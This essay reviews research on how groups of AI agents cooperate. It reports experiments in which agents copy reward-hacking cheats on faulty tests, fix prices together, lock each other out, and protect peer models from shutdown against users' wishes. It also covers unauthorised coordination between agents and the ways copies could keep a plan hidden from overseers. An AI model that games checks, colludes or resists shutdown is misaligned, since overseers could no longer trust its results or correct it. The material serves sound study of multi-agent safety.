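Agents coordinated worse when their work depended on each other's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Agents using two older models made hundreds of conflicting changes that never became part of the game. Agents using two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by not editing each other's files. Only agents using Claude Sonnet 5 both edited shared files and combined most of their work.

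Anthropic also tested whether groups could use knowledge that no single member had. It divided facts among four agents so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong choice, while the facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of one recent model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The ability to exchange text easily does not by itself make AI systems good at cooperating, but this kind of cooperation seems to be improving quickly.

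### How cheating spreads among agents

Human culture depends on people adopting what others do, and AI agents do this too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running on one OpenAI model. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass a particular test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly.

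Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could look up their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The agents may have copied the cheat because they learned from the label that cheating was allowed, or because they learned from the code how to pass. Vaid separated these explanations by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents still copied a cheat they had been told was punished, so seeing the method probably mattered too. Approval also had some effect without teammates. When lone agents merely read that code passing the tests would count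 as accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Three rounds after the first agents could have copied the cheat, 30 per cent were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

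This is good evidence that behaviour passes between AI agents socially, but weaker evidence of a lasting culture. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen a cheat that was accepted were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

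Models also differ in how they respond to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result may depend on the setting as well as the developer.

### Firms, symbiosis and superminds

If AI does gain power through groups, the automated firms that Patel expects are one form those groups could take. These firms could combine the skills of thousands of agents, even if no agent were a genius, and they would already have customers, money and legal rights.

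Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, expects people and machines to form a larger whole. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, he argues that humanity is already collectively superintelligent, while individuals are "only smart-ish". Most people in one study could not draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even though many of them cycled. He regards AI models as a compressed form of humanity's collective intelligence rather than an alien one.

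He compares AI to the few great transitions in the history of life, such as the one from single cells to animals. In each, smaller units joined into a larger one, divided the work and developed new ways to store information. People in cities have already made a similar change, since they depend on electricity and supply chains and could not live alone in a forest.

*Machine Culture*, by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development researchers who attribute human dominance to culture, predicts competition between "superminds", groups of people and AI systems that develop technology and institutions together. AI already affects which ideas spread by recommending videos and news, and it now produces new ideas too.

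These accounts fit human history better than a story about one brilliant machine, but they are not necessarily more reassuring. Humans could belong to a very powerful group and have little power within it. A cell in an animal doesn't control where the animal goes. Livestock have become far more numerous by living with people, but people decide when the animals die.

### Whether AI systems would side with one another

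Even if AI systems can cooperate well, they might not cooperate against people. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies had different goals despite having the same weights. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they locked each other out or stopped each other's programs. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or never ended, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

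Agents cooperated much more readily when they had a common interest. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents ran competing businesses. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without one, they matched each other's prices exactly by watching a public list. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes protected another model against its users' wishes, for example by interfering with a shutdown.

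Unauthorised coordination has also happened outside such experiments. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes agents that exchanged messages and methods when they should have been working separately. Some cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. They were trying to do well on a test, not to gain power over people, and Anderson thinks they probably found each other only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The case still shows that AI agents can act together without a long-term plan or any general loyalty to AI.

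Similarity could make a conspiracy of copies harder to expose. Suppose 100 conspirators each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 37 per cent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 99 per cent. Real agents fall between these two cases, since they have different instructions and histories. Similarity can also protect people, because a model that reliably reports wrongdoing will do so in every copy.

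Developers can't make AI safe simply by making it less cooperative. Anderson points out that training agents to work together may encourage collusion, but training them to resist manipulation may make them more aggressive towards rivals and harder to correct.

### Owners and mixed groups

People also own AI systems and the computers they run on. An owner can switch off a thousand copies at once, which no government can do to a thousand workers. Owners compete with each other, so one company's agents will often work against another's. If power comes from cooperation, this division is an important limit on what AI systems could do together.

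Ownership gives control only if the owners understand what their systems are doing and can act on it. In a 2022 exchange about Grace's essay, one participant imagined a future in which people owned the whole economy on paper but found it increasingly hard to get what they wanted from it. According to Anthropic, most institutions assume that people can supervise decisions as they happen, but agents may soon interact too fast for that. Owners who did keep control could use it against other people. Cheap copies of AI systems would let a small group do work that now requires the consent of thousands of employees.

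The economist Glen Weyl is more hopeful about groups that mix people and AI. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he regards corporations, democracies and religions as superintelligences that have existed for thousands of years. He thinks AI becomes dangerous and less useful when its designers separate it from people, because it no longer gets their feedback. His example of a successful group is the Japanese factory system *kaizen*, in which workers learned enough about the whole production process to improve their own part of it.

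Current AI teams give this view some support. Anthropic's agents needed human direction to make a game worth playing, and people's errors probably differ enough from AI's to make people worth including. But the team experiments of Kim, Vaid and their colleagues did not include people, so they cannot show whether mixed groups would do better. If human partners stopped being useful in business, as they did in chess, a firm could do better by removing people from its decisions, and its competitors would be under pressure to follow. Laws requiring a person to approve certain decisions could slow this if that person had the time and knowledge to refuse.
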